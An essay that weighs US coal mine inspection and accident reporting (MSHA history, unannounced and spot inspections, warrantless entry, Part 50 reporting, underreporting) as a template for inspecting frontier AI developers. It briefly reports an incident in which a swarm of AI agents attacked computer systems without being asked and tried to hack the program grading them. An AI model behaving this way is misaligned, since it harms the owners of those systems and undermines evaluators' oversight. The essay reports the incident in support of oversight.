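# US coal mine inspections and accident reporting as a model for inspecting frontier AI developers

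## Mine disasters, federal inspection and the argument for copying it

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), an agency in the US Department of Labor, must inspect every underground coal mine in its entirety at least four times a year, and nobody may give advance notice of an inspection. The operator, the company or person that runs the mine and is responsible for its safety, must report accidents to the government. The four yearly inspections date from the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 (the Coal Act). In 1977 Congress extended and strengthened that law in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act (the Mine Act), which covers mines of every kind.

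The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees most other workplaces, can afford to inspect only a small fraction of them in any year. *Mining Mining Data* (Morantz, 2008) cites an estimate that MSHA's enforcement budget per workplace was more than 400 times larger than OSHA's. Because MSHA's coverage is so complete, coal mining is an obvious place to look for a model for inspecting frontier AI developers.

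### From Monongah to the MINER Act

Congress built the system over about a century, usually after miners had died. In 1907 an explosion at the Monongah mine in West Virginia killed 362 people by MSHA's count. Morantz notes that Davitt McAteer's 2007 history of the disaster puts the toll above 500. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to research and investigate mine accidents. The bureau had no authority to inspect mines, according to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. A. B. Fleming, who had operated the Monongah mine, testified in favor of the bureau.

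In 1941 Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines but no safety rules to enforce. It wrote the first federal standards in 1947, provided no means of enforcing them and let them expire after a year. The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 required annual inspections at certain underground mines and let inspectors issue withdrawal orders, which require people to leave a mine until the operator corrects a danger or violation. Operators could be penalized for defying such an order but not for breaking a safety standard. The act also exempted surface mines and, until an amendment in 1966, small underground mines.

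In November 1968 an explosion at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and the Coal Act followed at the end of 1969. According to MSHA's summary of the statutes, the act introduced four inspections a year at each underground coal mine, coverage of surface mines, mandatory fines for all violations, criminal penalties for knowing and willful ones, and a right for miners to request an inspection.

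Farmington explains only part of that. *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold 2016) credits the act to a strike by the United Mine Workers, who wanted protection from coal dust and a fund for miners disabled by black lung, which the dust causes. In the early 1970s, black lung affected around a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years. The Coal Act limited the dust that miners could breathe and set up compensation for disabled miners, neither of which is a likely response to an explosion.

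In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement from the Bureau of Mines to a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because the Bureau was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources. In March 1976, two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 men, three of them federal inspectors. The Mine Act of 1977 put coal and all other mines under a single law, moved enforcement to the Department of Labor, and required miners to be trained and underground mines to have rescue teams.

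The most recent major statute followed an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006. Twelve miners died, most of them from carbon monoxide while they were trapped. Rescuers took 11 hours to enter the mine, according to *Coal Mine Safety and Health*, a report for Congress (Levine 2010). The Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act, or MINER Act, became law that June. Much of it addressed what had gone wrong at Sago. It required an emergency response plan for each underground coal mine, prompt notification of accidents and higher penalties.

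The Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* describes a pattern of "reactionary legislation" whose impact the coal lobby limited. The dates show at least that reform was slow, since the first law requiring four inspections a year came sixty-two years after the Monongah disaster.

### Frontier AI developers and the dangers at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples. California's SB 53, one of the laws that already govern such companies, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

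There are few frontier AI developers to inspect. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* proposes starting with the ten to twelve largest AI developers, including Chinese companies, whereas MSHA had about 14,800 active mining operations to inspect in 2007. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that a statute should target large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Mine law already works roughly this way, since the operator is responsible for whatever happens in the mine.

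In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four risks. A model might help someone carry out cyberattacks or make a biological weapon. People might lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. AI might also automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers faster. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly lists cyber offense, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment (whether a system's behavior matches what its makers intended).

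None of these has yet caused a disaster like Monongah. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was most alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei calls it the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the AI developer and a company that hosts AI models. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. A mine inspector would call it a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

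People outside an AI developer depend heavily on what the developer chooses to tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge the accuracy of the leading companies' safety and security claims. Inspection is one way to check those claims, and the mine inspection regime is unusually thorough.

### The argument in four premises

The case for copying it can be set out like this:

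1. Coal mining became much safer after 1969.
2. Unannounced inspection and compulsory reporting caused a substantial part of the gain.
3. They worked through features that can be named, such as surprise, complete coverage, prompt reports and the power to order people out.
4. Those features exist at AI developers or can be created there.

Therefore the mine regime is a template for inspecting AI developers.

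Premise 1 is the least controversial of the four, but the starting date matters. Levine found that the yearly number of deaths in coal mine accidents fell almost steadily between 1925 and 2005. The decline began more than forty years before the Coal Act, so the Act cannot account for all of it. The workforce also shrank, and fewer miners means fewer deaths even if the work is just as dangerous.

On the mining side, the argument could most easily fail at premise 2. Levine thought it would be very difficult to determine conclusively how much of the progress was due to MSHA, since operators might have adopted many of its requirements anyway. Morantz reports that most accounts credit federal regulation with the sharp fall in fatality rates in the 1970s, and that the early statistical studies tend to agree. But the effect of regulation is hard to isolate because the Coal Act covered all mines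 at once, which left no unaffected mines for comparison, and it came during a period of labor unrest and economic upheaval.

Even if premise 2 holds, premise 3 depends on which part of the Coal Act reduced deaths. The Act brought in more inspections, mandatory fines, stronger safety standards and new rights for miners all at once. A fall in deaths after 1969 is therefore evidence for the whole package, but much weaker evidence for unannounced inspections or for inspecting four times a year.

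Surprise inspections may also have existed in the statute but not in practice. Terry Lilly, a former foreman, told Arnold that managers knew inspectors were coming "before they even set foot belowground" and used the time to put dust monitors where the air was fresh. This is one man's account, and it concerns dust, not explosions. But if such warnings were common, whatever inspections achieved in those mines did not depend on surprise.

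Premise 4 moves from mines to AI, and part of it looks achievable. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes outside evaluators as having worked with the developers on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis". In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them desks, access badges and a right to publish key findings. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with them. So a developer can provide access when it wants to, but a mine operator has to admit inspectors. An arrangement that depends on the company's consent lacks the right of entry that Congress did not give federal mine inspectors until 1941.

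The argument for copying mine inspection depends on measurement as well as access. Mine inspectors check methane, ventilation, dust and roof supports against written standards. No instrument gives a comparable reading of whether people will keep control of an AI model. Inspections of an AI developer could have every feature of mine inspections and still accomplish little if the inspectors did not know what to measure.

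### Three readings of "template"

How much weight the premises must bear depends on what one means by a template.

In the most literal version of the argument, lawmakers would copy the rules themselves: four complete, unannounced inspections of each developer a year, a list of events that the developer must report at once, and inspectors with the power to stop work. This version needs all four premises in a strong form because it assumes that the particular rules matter. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections" to enforce limits on AI development in the United States and China, which resemble the mine law's requirement to inspect everything.

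Quarterly inspections are harder to defend. In September 2026 Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. On the coal mine schedule, inspectors would visit a developer only two to four times in that period.

A looser reading copies the functions of mine inspection but not necessarily its methods. An unannounced visit lets an inspector see the mine as it runs on an ordinary day. The agency learns of a danger from compulsory accident reports before it recurs elsewhere, and a withdrawal order takes the decision to stop work away from the person who loses money by stopping. Other arrangements might serve the same functions. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* borrows from financial regulation, where officials monitor a company continuously and can ask for its private information.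 At an AI developer, that could include logs of a model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Supervisors who are always present have less need for unannounced visits.

This reading is easier to satisfy, but the fall in coal deaths, to whatever extent inspection caused it, is evidence only for the kind of inspection that mines had. Bank-style supervision would need to be judged on its own record.

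On the remaining reading, the mines offer only the political lesson that law follows disaster. This lesson doesn't depend on any of the four premises, because it concerns when Congress acts, not whether its laws work. The history only partly supports it. The Coal Act passed in good part because of a strike and a slow-developing disease, and disasters do not always produce laws. After a collapse at Utah's Crandall Canyon mine in 2007 killed six miners and three rescuers, the House passed a bill to strengthen the MINER Act, but it never became law. Neither did the bill that followed the explosion at Upper Big Branch in 2010.

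Even where the lesson holds, people can draw different conclusions from it. Some may conclude that a strict AI law has to wait for a catastrophe. Others, including Amodei, think lawmakers should use near misses to pass one sooner. Each of the mine disasters that led Congress to act killed at least a dozen people, so mining history gives little reason to expect that an incident in which nobody was hurt will be enough.

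### The dispute over historical analogies

Some of the disagreement is about whether old industries are any guide to AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, uses several of them to criticize SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its steamboat history closely resembles the history of coal mining. An 1838 act required steamboat owners to have their boats inspected, but it never defined what counted as safe and left local judges to appoint the inspectors. Boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress wrote detailed standards but still left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded and burned, probably killing more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a central inspection service until 1871. The note concludes that safety law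 for a dangerous technology should be specific and centrally enforced.

The same note also covers Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and capped speeds at four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the rules with heavy steam engines in mind, but they also applied to much lighter motor cars until 1896, and some commentators blame them for Britain's loss of its early lead in the car industry. The lesson of this case is to beware of writing strict rules too early. To reconcile its cases, the note recommends technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt. This is sensible advice, but a legislator would still have to decide whether AI in 2026 is more like the steamboat or the motor car.

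People who favor regulation also choose their precedents selectively. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* argues that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power all had binding standards before they had a mature safety science, and that the standards produced the science. In coal mining the order was closer to the reverse, since the Bureau of Mines had been doing research for 37 years before Congress wrote the first federal safety standards.

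The choice of analogy also tends to determine the proposed remedy. In June 2026 Amodei likened AI models to airplanes and wanted tests that could block a model's release. Three months later he cited banking as a precedent and proposed evaluators who work inside the company. The coal mine analogy leads to surprise inspections. Coal's advantage over most of these precedents is its data, because operators have had to report accidents mine by mine for decades. Researchers can check the first two premises against that record instead of arguing over which industry AI resembles.

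## What counts as an unannounced inspection of a mine

Section 103(a) of the Mine Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, requires four inspections a year at each underground mine and at least two complete inspections a year at each surface mine. MSHA calls all of these regular inspections. Inspectors have the right to enter every mine, and they look for imminent danger and for violations of the safety and health standards. The section bans advance notice of inspections, with one exception that lets federal health officials announce their information-gathering visits.

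To inspect an entire mine under MSHA's *General Inspection Procedures Handbook* (2019), inspectors cover every area where people work or soon will, including contractors' areas, even if no miners are there at the time. They mark where they have been on a map, with dates and initials, so that they don't miss anything. They also come on different days and shifts as needed, so a regular inspection of a large mine is a series of visits.

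MSHA's *Program Policy Manual* requires one inspection of an underground mine in any quarter in which the mine is open to inspection for at least 45 days, and one of a surface mine in any half-year in which it is open for at least 90 days. A surface mine that works only intermittently needs one inspection a year. If an operator turns the inspector away, MSHA records an attempted inspection and doesn't have to complete another in that period, so a mine can meet the requirement without an inspector having seen it.

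### Why Congress banned notice

Before 1977, people in the coalfields would phone a mine to say inspectors were on their way, according to *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022). At underground mines, surface staff also phoned the miners below when inspectors arrived.

People in underground mines can exploit a warning unusually easily because inspectors take so long to reach the miners. *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor* (White, 2022), an appeals court opinion about a Kentucky mine, cites an inspector's testimony that the trip from the surface to the working areas took about 35 minutes. In that time a miner could hang a curtain to direct fresh air, bolt the roof and clean up loose coal, which can burn. Nobody could redesign a mine's ventilation that quickly, so surprise helps most with hazards that people can quickly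 fix or hide.

Anyone who gives advance notice faces a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in prison. Operators also face civil penalties, which can be much larger. The penalty in the Kentucky case was $18,742. MSHA also applies the ban to its own staff. Only employees who need to know may see inspection schedules or learn which mines an inspector covers.

Inspectors developed a technique called "capture the phones", in which one inspector stays on the surface and listens for warnings on the mine's phone line while the others go underground. Doran and Lopez credit aggressive enforcement in the first decade of the Mine Act with a steady decline in violations for warning of inspections from the 1990s through the 2010s, though they have seen signs of a recent rise. The violations include only the warnings that inspectors caught. Staff at Upper Big Branch, the mine that exploded in 2010,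 were still giving warnings.

### One inspection, from the gate to the coal face

An inspector prepares by reading MSHA's file on the mine, which contains records of the mine's past violations and accidents and its plans for ventilation, roof support and emergencies. Inspectors can't inspect a mine where they worked in the past two years, or any mine of a company that employed them in the past year.

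At the mine, the inspector shows credentials if asked and tells the operator and the miners' representative what type of inspection this is. The visit is no longer secret, so the inspector has to move quickly. The MSHA handbook allows only a limited look at the most recent records of the operator's own safety checks, including pre-shift checks, before the physical inspection begins. Inspectors also vary their routes and starting points from one inspection to the next.

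Under section 103(f), a representative of the operator and a representative of the miners may accompany the inspector. If the miners' representative works for the operator, the operator must pay that person's normal wages during the inspection. If the miners have no representative, the inspector talks to a reasonable number of miners, whom MSHA wants selected at random. The inspector does not wait for a representative who is unavailable.

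The party normally goes underground before looking at the surface buildings, and visits the working sections first. A mantrip, a vehicle that carries miners, may take them there. At the coal face, where miners cut the coal, the inspector watches a complete cycle of work, looks at the condition of the roof and checks for dust and loose coal. To test the methane monitor on a cutting machine, the inspector exposes it to a known concentration of methane and accepts a reading within 10 percent of the true value.

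Away from the face, inspectors measure the air where it enters the mine, where it reaches the working sections and where it leaves. They travel the full length of at least one passage in each intake and return airway. They also sample the air behind some of the seals, the barriers that close off disused areas. They take dust samples in each of the four yearly inspections of an underground coal mine. They examine about a quarter of the emergency breathing devices that miners carry or keep near the working area, and ask miners whether they know the escape routes.

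The inspector also compares the operator's examination records with the actual condition of the mine, and may accompany the mine's examiners on their rounds. This can reveal that an operator signed for safety checks that nobody did, which might not be clear from the records alone.

Throughout the inspection, the inspector discusses problems with the operator and the miners' representative. If the inspector finds a violation, they write a citation with a deadline for correcting it, or in more serious cases may order people out. The inspection ends with what MSHA's *Mine Inspections* calls a close-out conference, where the inspector explains the results to the operator. The operator then has 10 days to request a further meeting at MSHA's district office.

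### Spot inspections at gassy mines

Coal gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air. For mines with a lot of it, or with certain other dangers, section 103(i) of the Mine Act requires spot inspections on top of the regular ones:

| Condition at the mine | Minimum frequency of spot inspections |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000,000 cubic feet of methane in 24 hours | One every 5 working days |
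| A gas ignition or explosion that caused death or serious injury in the past five years | One every 5 working days |
| Some other especially hazardous condition | One every 5 working days |
| More than 500,000 cubic feet of methane in 24 hours | One every 10 working days |
| More than 200,000 cubic feet of methane in 24 hours | One every 15 working days |

A spot inspection can cover just part of the mine, and it concentrates on the danger that put the mine on the schedule.

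The law requires these inspections to come "at irregular intervals". If an inspector came every fifth day, the operator could have the ventilation in order on those days and neglect it on others. MSHA therefore divides the calendar into blocks of five working days and inspects at least once in each block, so successive inspections can be anywhere from one to nine working days apart.

The method still gives the operator some clues, because a schedule can't guarantee a minimum frequency and also be completely unpredictable. If four days of a block pass without a visit, the inspector has to come on the fifth. If the inspector comes on the first day, the operator can probably relax for the other four, although MSHA is free to send someone again. An agency could avoid this by giving every day the same one-in-five chance of an inspection, but then any given run of ten working days would have about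 a one-in-nine chance of passing without a visit, which is a long gap for a mine at risk of an explosion.

Spot inspections can be very intensive. *MSHA v. Tracey & Partners* (Ford, Doyle and Nelson, 1989) describes a Pennsylvania mine with only three to five underground miners. After a methane explosion seriously injured three miners there in 1982, MSHA put the mine on the five-day schedule. In one 24-month period, it had 142 inspection days, more than one for every three days it operated, and inspectors issued 24 citations.

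Two days after the fifth anniversary of the explosion, the managing partner refused to allow another spot inspection but offered to permit any other kind. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes under the Mine Act, upheld the refusal because the five years were over and MSHA had not shown any other ground for the schedule. Inspectors have a broad right of entry, but each inspection needs a legal basis.

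### Entry without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The business had come up in OSHA's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant.

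In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant, or something equivalent, to inspect a workplace when the owner doesn't consent. OSHA's statute covered a vast range of businesses and gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. A warrant would assure the owner that a neutral officer had checked the inspection against the law and a general plan. OSHA wouldn't need evidence of a violation to get one, and it could apply without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

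Two months after that decision, a mine inspector visited a Wisconsin quarry company to see whether it had corrected 25 earlier violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, demanded a warrant. This time the government won when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981) that mine inspectors don't need a warrant. Among other reasons, the majority cited mining's notorious history of accidents and said Congress could reasonably conclude that warrants would get in the way of enforcement. It quoted a 1977 Senate report on the "notorious ease" with which operators could hide hazards if warned.

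The most important reason was that the Mine Act already did much of what a warrant would do. It required a minimum number of inspections at every mine and let operators know which standards they had to meet. Mine inspectors therefore had much less freedom than OSHA inspectors to choose whom to search and what to search for. The Act also prohibited forcible entry. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise special privacy concerns at the hearing. In an earlier case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

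The U.S. Supreme Court warned that inspections without a warrant might be unconstitutional if they were so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner had no real expectation of them. Operators therefore have to know that inspectors will come, even though they can't know the day. MSHA's regular schedule lets it inspect without warrants, but also makes its visits easier to predict.

Justice Potter Stewart argued in dissent that the Court had previously allowed warrantless inspections only in industries with a long tradition of close supervision, such as liquor. Under the new test, he wrote, Congress could call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and then inspect it without warrants. He also pointed out that officials could get a warrant without alerting the operator, which is a good answer to the majority's worry about concealment. The majority replied that if a long history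 of regulation were essential, Congress could never authorize warrantless inspections in a new industry such as nuclear power.

That reply would help a government that wanted to inspect AI developers, but the decision in Barlow's case could be a problem. The Court also rejected OSHA's claim that its inspectors could search a wide range of company documents without a warrant, and much of the evidence at an AI developer would be in its records.

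An operator who turns away a mine inspector gets a citation and usually about 30 minutes to reconsider. After that the inspector issues a formal order, and MSHA considers going to court. MSHA also treats some indirect tactics as refusals, such as pulling miners out when the inspector arrives, cutting the power, or keeping the gate locked and avoiding the inspector while production continues. An inspector who feels threatened should leave. The Pennsylvania mine kept spot inspectors out for more than five weeks in 1987. Refusing entry can delay an inspection, but the operator can't do it secretly and risks penalties if the inspection was lawful.

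### Audits, tests, scheduled visits and resident inspectors

Mine inspectors read records, but they spend most of their effort examining the mine itself. Auditors, by contrast, usually rely on records and normally arrange access in advance.

A product test can show what a product, such as a machine or an AI model, does under the conditions of the test, but not how the company behaves on an ordinary night shift. MSHA may run a similar test before approving an operator's plan for controlling dust. It announces a technical inspection, lets the operator adjust the controls, and then measures the dust to find out whether the plan is good enough. At regular inspections, inspectors check whether the operator is following the plan. Advance notice could ruin these regular inspections, but it does no harm to the technical one.

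MSHA can also schedule visits for technical assistance, training or research. Inspectors may give notice of these visits only when there is a need and a supervisor has approved it.

A resident inspector works at one site all the time, so people there expect to see the inspector but may not know in advance what the inspector will examine. Very large mines come close to having a resident inspector. The company in the Kentucky case argued that inspectors were on its property almost every day. The continuous supervision that some people propose for AI developers also resembles a resident inspector more than a regular mine inspection.

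### Hard cases

If a guard at the gate radios underground that inspectors have arrived, does that count as "advance" notice, given that the inspection has arguably begun? The Kentucky case settled a very similar question. In April 2012, inspectors arrived at the Paradise No. 9 mine after an anonymous complaint and told the dispatcher on the surface not to alert anyone below. A miner phoned up and asked, "do we have any company outside?" An inspector listening in heard the dispatcher reply, "yeah, I think there is."

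The company said that the dispatcher hadn't known where the inspectors were going or why. White rejected this defense because inspectors rarely share their plans, so accepting it would let dispatchers report inspectors' movements to miners all day. The company also argued that inspectors were nearly always on the property, so the reply revealed nothing new. The court asked why, in that case, the miner had used a code. It upheld the citation in May 2022, ten years after the phone call.

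The company had also claimed that the ban violated its right to free speech. It proposed a narrower rule against disclosing where inspectors were going or what they might inspect. White responded with a strong argument for banning even vague warnings. Under the narrower rule, a mine could sound a siren whenever inspectors arrived. Miners would have time to hide violations, and they would know that they could safely break the rules whenever the siren was silent.

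The law is less clear about accidental warnings. The Review Commission had written that a violation doesn't require intent, but the appeals court declined to adopt that view. At Paradise No. 9, anyone underground could hear the dispatcher call for a mantrip and guess that a visitor was waiting. The court treated that call as evidence of what the miner understood, and the dispatcher's reply as the violation.

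Another difficult case comes from Doran and Lopez, lawyers whose article advises mine operators. On the second day of an inspection, a supervisor inferred from the inspector's pace that the storage yard would probably be next and sent people to see if it needed cleaning. The inspector issued a citation for advance notice. The lawyers doubt that it was justified, since the inspector had been on site for a day and a half and operators may assign cleaning work. They add that inspectors sometimes fault operators for failing to fix obvious problems during an inspection. If the supervisor made a mistake, it was mentioning the inspector when giving the order. A rule that depends on how a supervisor words an instruction is hard to defend, because the yard gets cleaned either way.

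People can sometimes guess when a mine will be inspected even though nobody has given notice. If an underground mine has had no regular inspection by the last weeks of a quarter, the manager can reasonably expect one soon. This doesn't break the law, but it makes the inspection less of a surprise. MSHA also accepts that the normal progress of an inspection may reveal which areas remain, which reduces the surprise further.

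MSHA also permits some arrangements that it considers essential. An inspector may set a meeting place for a night-shift visit so that representatives can come, or plan an electrical inspection for a time when the power will be off. If a miner reports an imminent danger, the law requires MSHA to tell the operator at once, which almost always reveals that an inspector is coming.

An inspection counts as unannounced if nobody improperly disclosed it in advance, even if people at the mine expected it. It matters more for safety whether people in a particular part of the mine had time to change conditions there before the inspector reached it.

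### How big the system is

In fiscal 2025, MSHA counted 886 coal mines with 62,901 miners, including contractors. Its inspectors spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine, or 28 eight-hour days. At the country's 11,682 other mines, the average was 21 hours. The coal average covers both small surface mines and large underground ones, so it doesn't describe a typical mine of either kind.

In 1984 there were 5,612 coal mines, and inspectors spent an average of 114 hours at each. Hours per mine have almost doubled since then, but so has the size of the average mine, from about 38 miners to 71. Inspection time is therefore still roughly three hours per miner, though it has varied over the years. The sharpest increase came from 2007 to 2008, when the average rose from 154 hours per mine to 219 as MSHA caught up after missing required inspections.

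MSHA may soon have fewer people for this work. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, it sought nearly 10 percent less money than the year before, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The request would fund 1,590 full-time positions, down from 1,635, with 46 fewer in enforcement. Even then, MSHA would have about one employee for every eight mines. It would still try to carry out every inspection the law requires, and Congress has the final say on the budget.

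## What mine operators must report, and how complete the reports are

Between inspections, MSHA depends on operators to tell it what has gone wrong. The rules are in Part 50 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In eCFR's *Part 50*, the government's online text, "accident" has a wider meaning than usual. It covers twelve kinds of event. Three involve casualties: a death at the mine, an injury there that could reasonably have caused death, and an event at the mine that kills or injures someone elsewhere. The operator must report the other nine even if nobody is hurt:

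| Event | When the operator must report it |
|---|---|
| Entrapment | It lasts more than 30 minutes or could reasonably cause death |
| Inundation by liquid or gas | Whenever it is unplanned |
| Ignition or explosion of gas or dust | Whenever it is unplanned |
| Fire | It is still burning 10 minutes after discovery underground, or 30 minutes on the surface |
| Ignition or explosion of explosives | Whenever it is unplanned |
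| Fall of the roof or a side wall | The roof breaks at or above the zone where the roof bolts are anchored, or the fall blocks air or passage |
| Outburst of coal or rock | Miners have to withdraw, or work stops for more than an hour |
| Unstable waste pile or dammed pond | It fails, needs emergency action or makes people evacuate |
| Damage to a hoist | It endangers someone or interferes with use of the hoist for more than 30 minutes |

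Roof bolts are long steel rods that miners fix into the rock overhead to hold it up. If the roof breaks at or above their anchor point, the bolts have failed. Most of the tests in the table require only measuring time or distance, and only a few require judging how bad the event could have been.

### The call, the form and the quarterly return

The operator must call MSHA within 15 minutes of when it knows, or should know, that an accident has happened, so managers can't delay the deadline by not asking whether one has. MSHA staffs the phone line around the clock and, according to MSHA's *Emergencies*, also takes anonymous hazard reports on it.

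After the call, MSHA's district manager decides whether to investigate. Any investigation must start within 24 hours. The operator may not alter the site until all investigations are complete, unless MSHA gives permission or the change is needed to rescue someone, remove an imminent danger or save equipment from destruction. The operator must also do its own investigation of every accident and injury, and write down the cause and the steps it will take to prevent another. It can't substitute MSHA's investigation for its own.

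The operator must send MSHA a written form about the accident within ten working days. It must also send one for each occupational injury or illness, even if no listed accident caused it. An injury counts if the miner needs medical treatment, loses consciousness, can't do the whole job on a later day, or has to change jobs. First aid alone doesn't count, and the regulations distinguish it from medical treatment in detail. For example, stitches are treatment, but a tetanus shot is first aid. A butterfly closure, an adhesive strip that holds a cut together, is first aid only if its purpose is cosmetic.

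The operator also files a quarterly return with the number of people employed, the hours they worked and the coal they produced. MSHA uses the hours to calculate an injury rate:

injury rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A mine's injury rate is its number of injuries divided by the hours its miners worked, multiplied by 200,000. A hundred people working 2,000 hours each would work 200,000 hours, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time miners per year. A mine with five injuries in 250,000 hours has a rate of 4.

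An operator can make this rate look better by overstating hours as well as by leaving out injuries. From 1986 to 1988, the coal company Consol reported its estimates of how long employees were at its mines instead of the hours they worked. MSHA discovered this in an audit and issued citations, and the Review Commission (FMSHRC) upheld a judge's decision against the company.

### What changed after Sago

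Before 2006, operators had to notify MSHA immediately, but the rule set no limit in minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification* (2006) dates the 15-minute limit to March 9, 2006, two months after the explosion at Sago, where the operator had been late in notifying MSHA. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Commission Decides Sago Mine Case Accident Reporting Requirements*, describes the Review Commission as applying a rigid standard even though human nature had played a part in the delay.

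The firm warned operators that 15 minutes is too short to research whether an event is reportable. It also noted that the clock starts when management learns of the event, which may be before the company's safety staff do. It advised operators to call when in doubt. A regulator probably wants this too, since an unnecessary call does little harm compared with a late rescue.

Under the March version, operators had to try MSHA's district office first, then its headquarters if they couldn't get through. A final rule in December 2006 replaced this with one toll-free number, according to MSHA's *Immediately Reportable Accidents and Injuries*. The rule also made underground fires reportable if they weren't put out within 10 minutes, down from 30. Mine Safety Center's *MSHA Part 50 Enforcement Increase Begins Today* puts the penalty for failing to report a serious accident within 15 minutes at $5,000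 to $60,000.

### Emergency notices, injury records and near misses

An emergency notice gets help on the way while there may still be people to rescue, and it lets MSHA secure the evidence before anyone cleans up the site, so speed matters more than detail. Injury records are used to count and compare injuries. The operator files a separate form for each injured miner, with details such as the job, the equipment and the part of the body injured, and a week's delay does little harm.

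Near-miss reports are meant to reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. Part 50 has no separate system for them. If an event in the table injures nobody, the operator makes the same emergency call and sends the same form, leaving out the parts about an injured person.

The reporting rules make near-miss reporting compulsory, but only for events on the list. For example, an operator doesn't have to report a slab of rock that lands right beside a miner if it fell from below the anchorage zone and didn't block air or passage, even though the miner would certainly consider it a near miss.

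### A roof fall that injures nobody

Suppose a miner on the way to work finds that the roof of an escapeway, an emergency route out of the mine, fell overnight, and that the rock broke above the anchored ends of the roof bolts. A manager has to call MSHA within 15 minutes. MSHA's *Reporting of Unplanned Roof Falls in Accordance with 30 C.F.R. § 50.10* (2012) explains that operators must report such falls in "active workings", the places where miners normally have to work or travel, which include escapeways.

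MSHA may send an investigator within 24 hours or decide not to investigate. Either way, the operator does its own investigation and sends the form within ten working days. The operator also marks the fall on a map of the mine, which it must keep available to inspectors and miners.

The map informs the mine's roof control plan, which sets out how the operator will support the roof. MSHA reviews the plan at least every six months, taking roof falls into account. If the falls show that the plan is inadequate, the operator must propose changes, such as longer bolts. Several falls in neighboring passages could indicate a weak layer of rock, while a single fall may have been bad luck.

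The form also becomes an entry in MSHA's public accident database, which had 267,455 entries with 57 attributes each in June 2025, according to *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry* (Kelley and Roghanchi, 2026). Kelley and Roghanchi trained models on the past accidents and violations of individual mines to predict what kinds would happen there next. The models did better than chance, particularly for the most common kinds of accident. An operator could use such predictions to decide which training its miners need.

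The most direct result of this fall is a safer plan for the mine where it happened. The fall is unlikely to lead to a new national rule on its own, and it would not lead to a fatality alert, a one-page notice in which MSHA explains how a miner died and how to prevent similar deaths.

MSHA's guidance also exempts some rock falls from reporting. In one of its examples, an operator doesn't have to report that three feet of rock fell in an airway with six-foot bolts, because the fall didn't block air or passage. Operators also don't have to report falls in areas they have already closed off to miners.

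### How many injuries go unreported

Operators have good reasons to want a low injury rate, since a high one can increase the cost of workers' compensation and bring more enforcement, according to an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general quoted by Claims Journal (2014). If a mine's rate falls, MSHA therefore has to find out whether the mine got safer or the operator just stopped reporting injuries.

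An MSHA task force estimated from 1984 and 1985 audits of 433 mines that coal operators had failed to report about 13 percent of injuries. Among injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a day, they had failed to report about 9 percent.

For *Mine Safety* (1987), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether injuries in 1985 compensation claims for lost workdays at 34 mines in Colorado and Ohio also appeared in MSHA's records. At the 17 coal mines, 25 of 228 injuries (11 percent) were missing. At the 17 other mines, 17 of 92 (18.5 percent) were missing. More than half of the 34 mines had left out at least one injury. Eighteen operators blamed mostly administrative errors and confusing rules, and the other 16 thought there was little or no underreporting.

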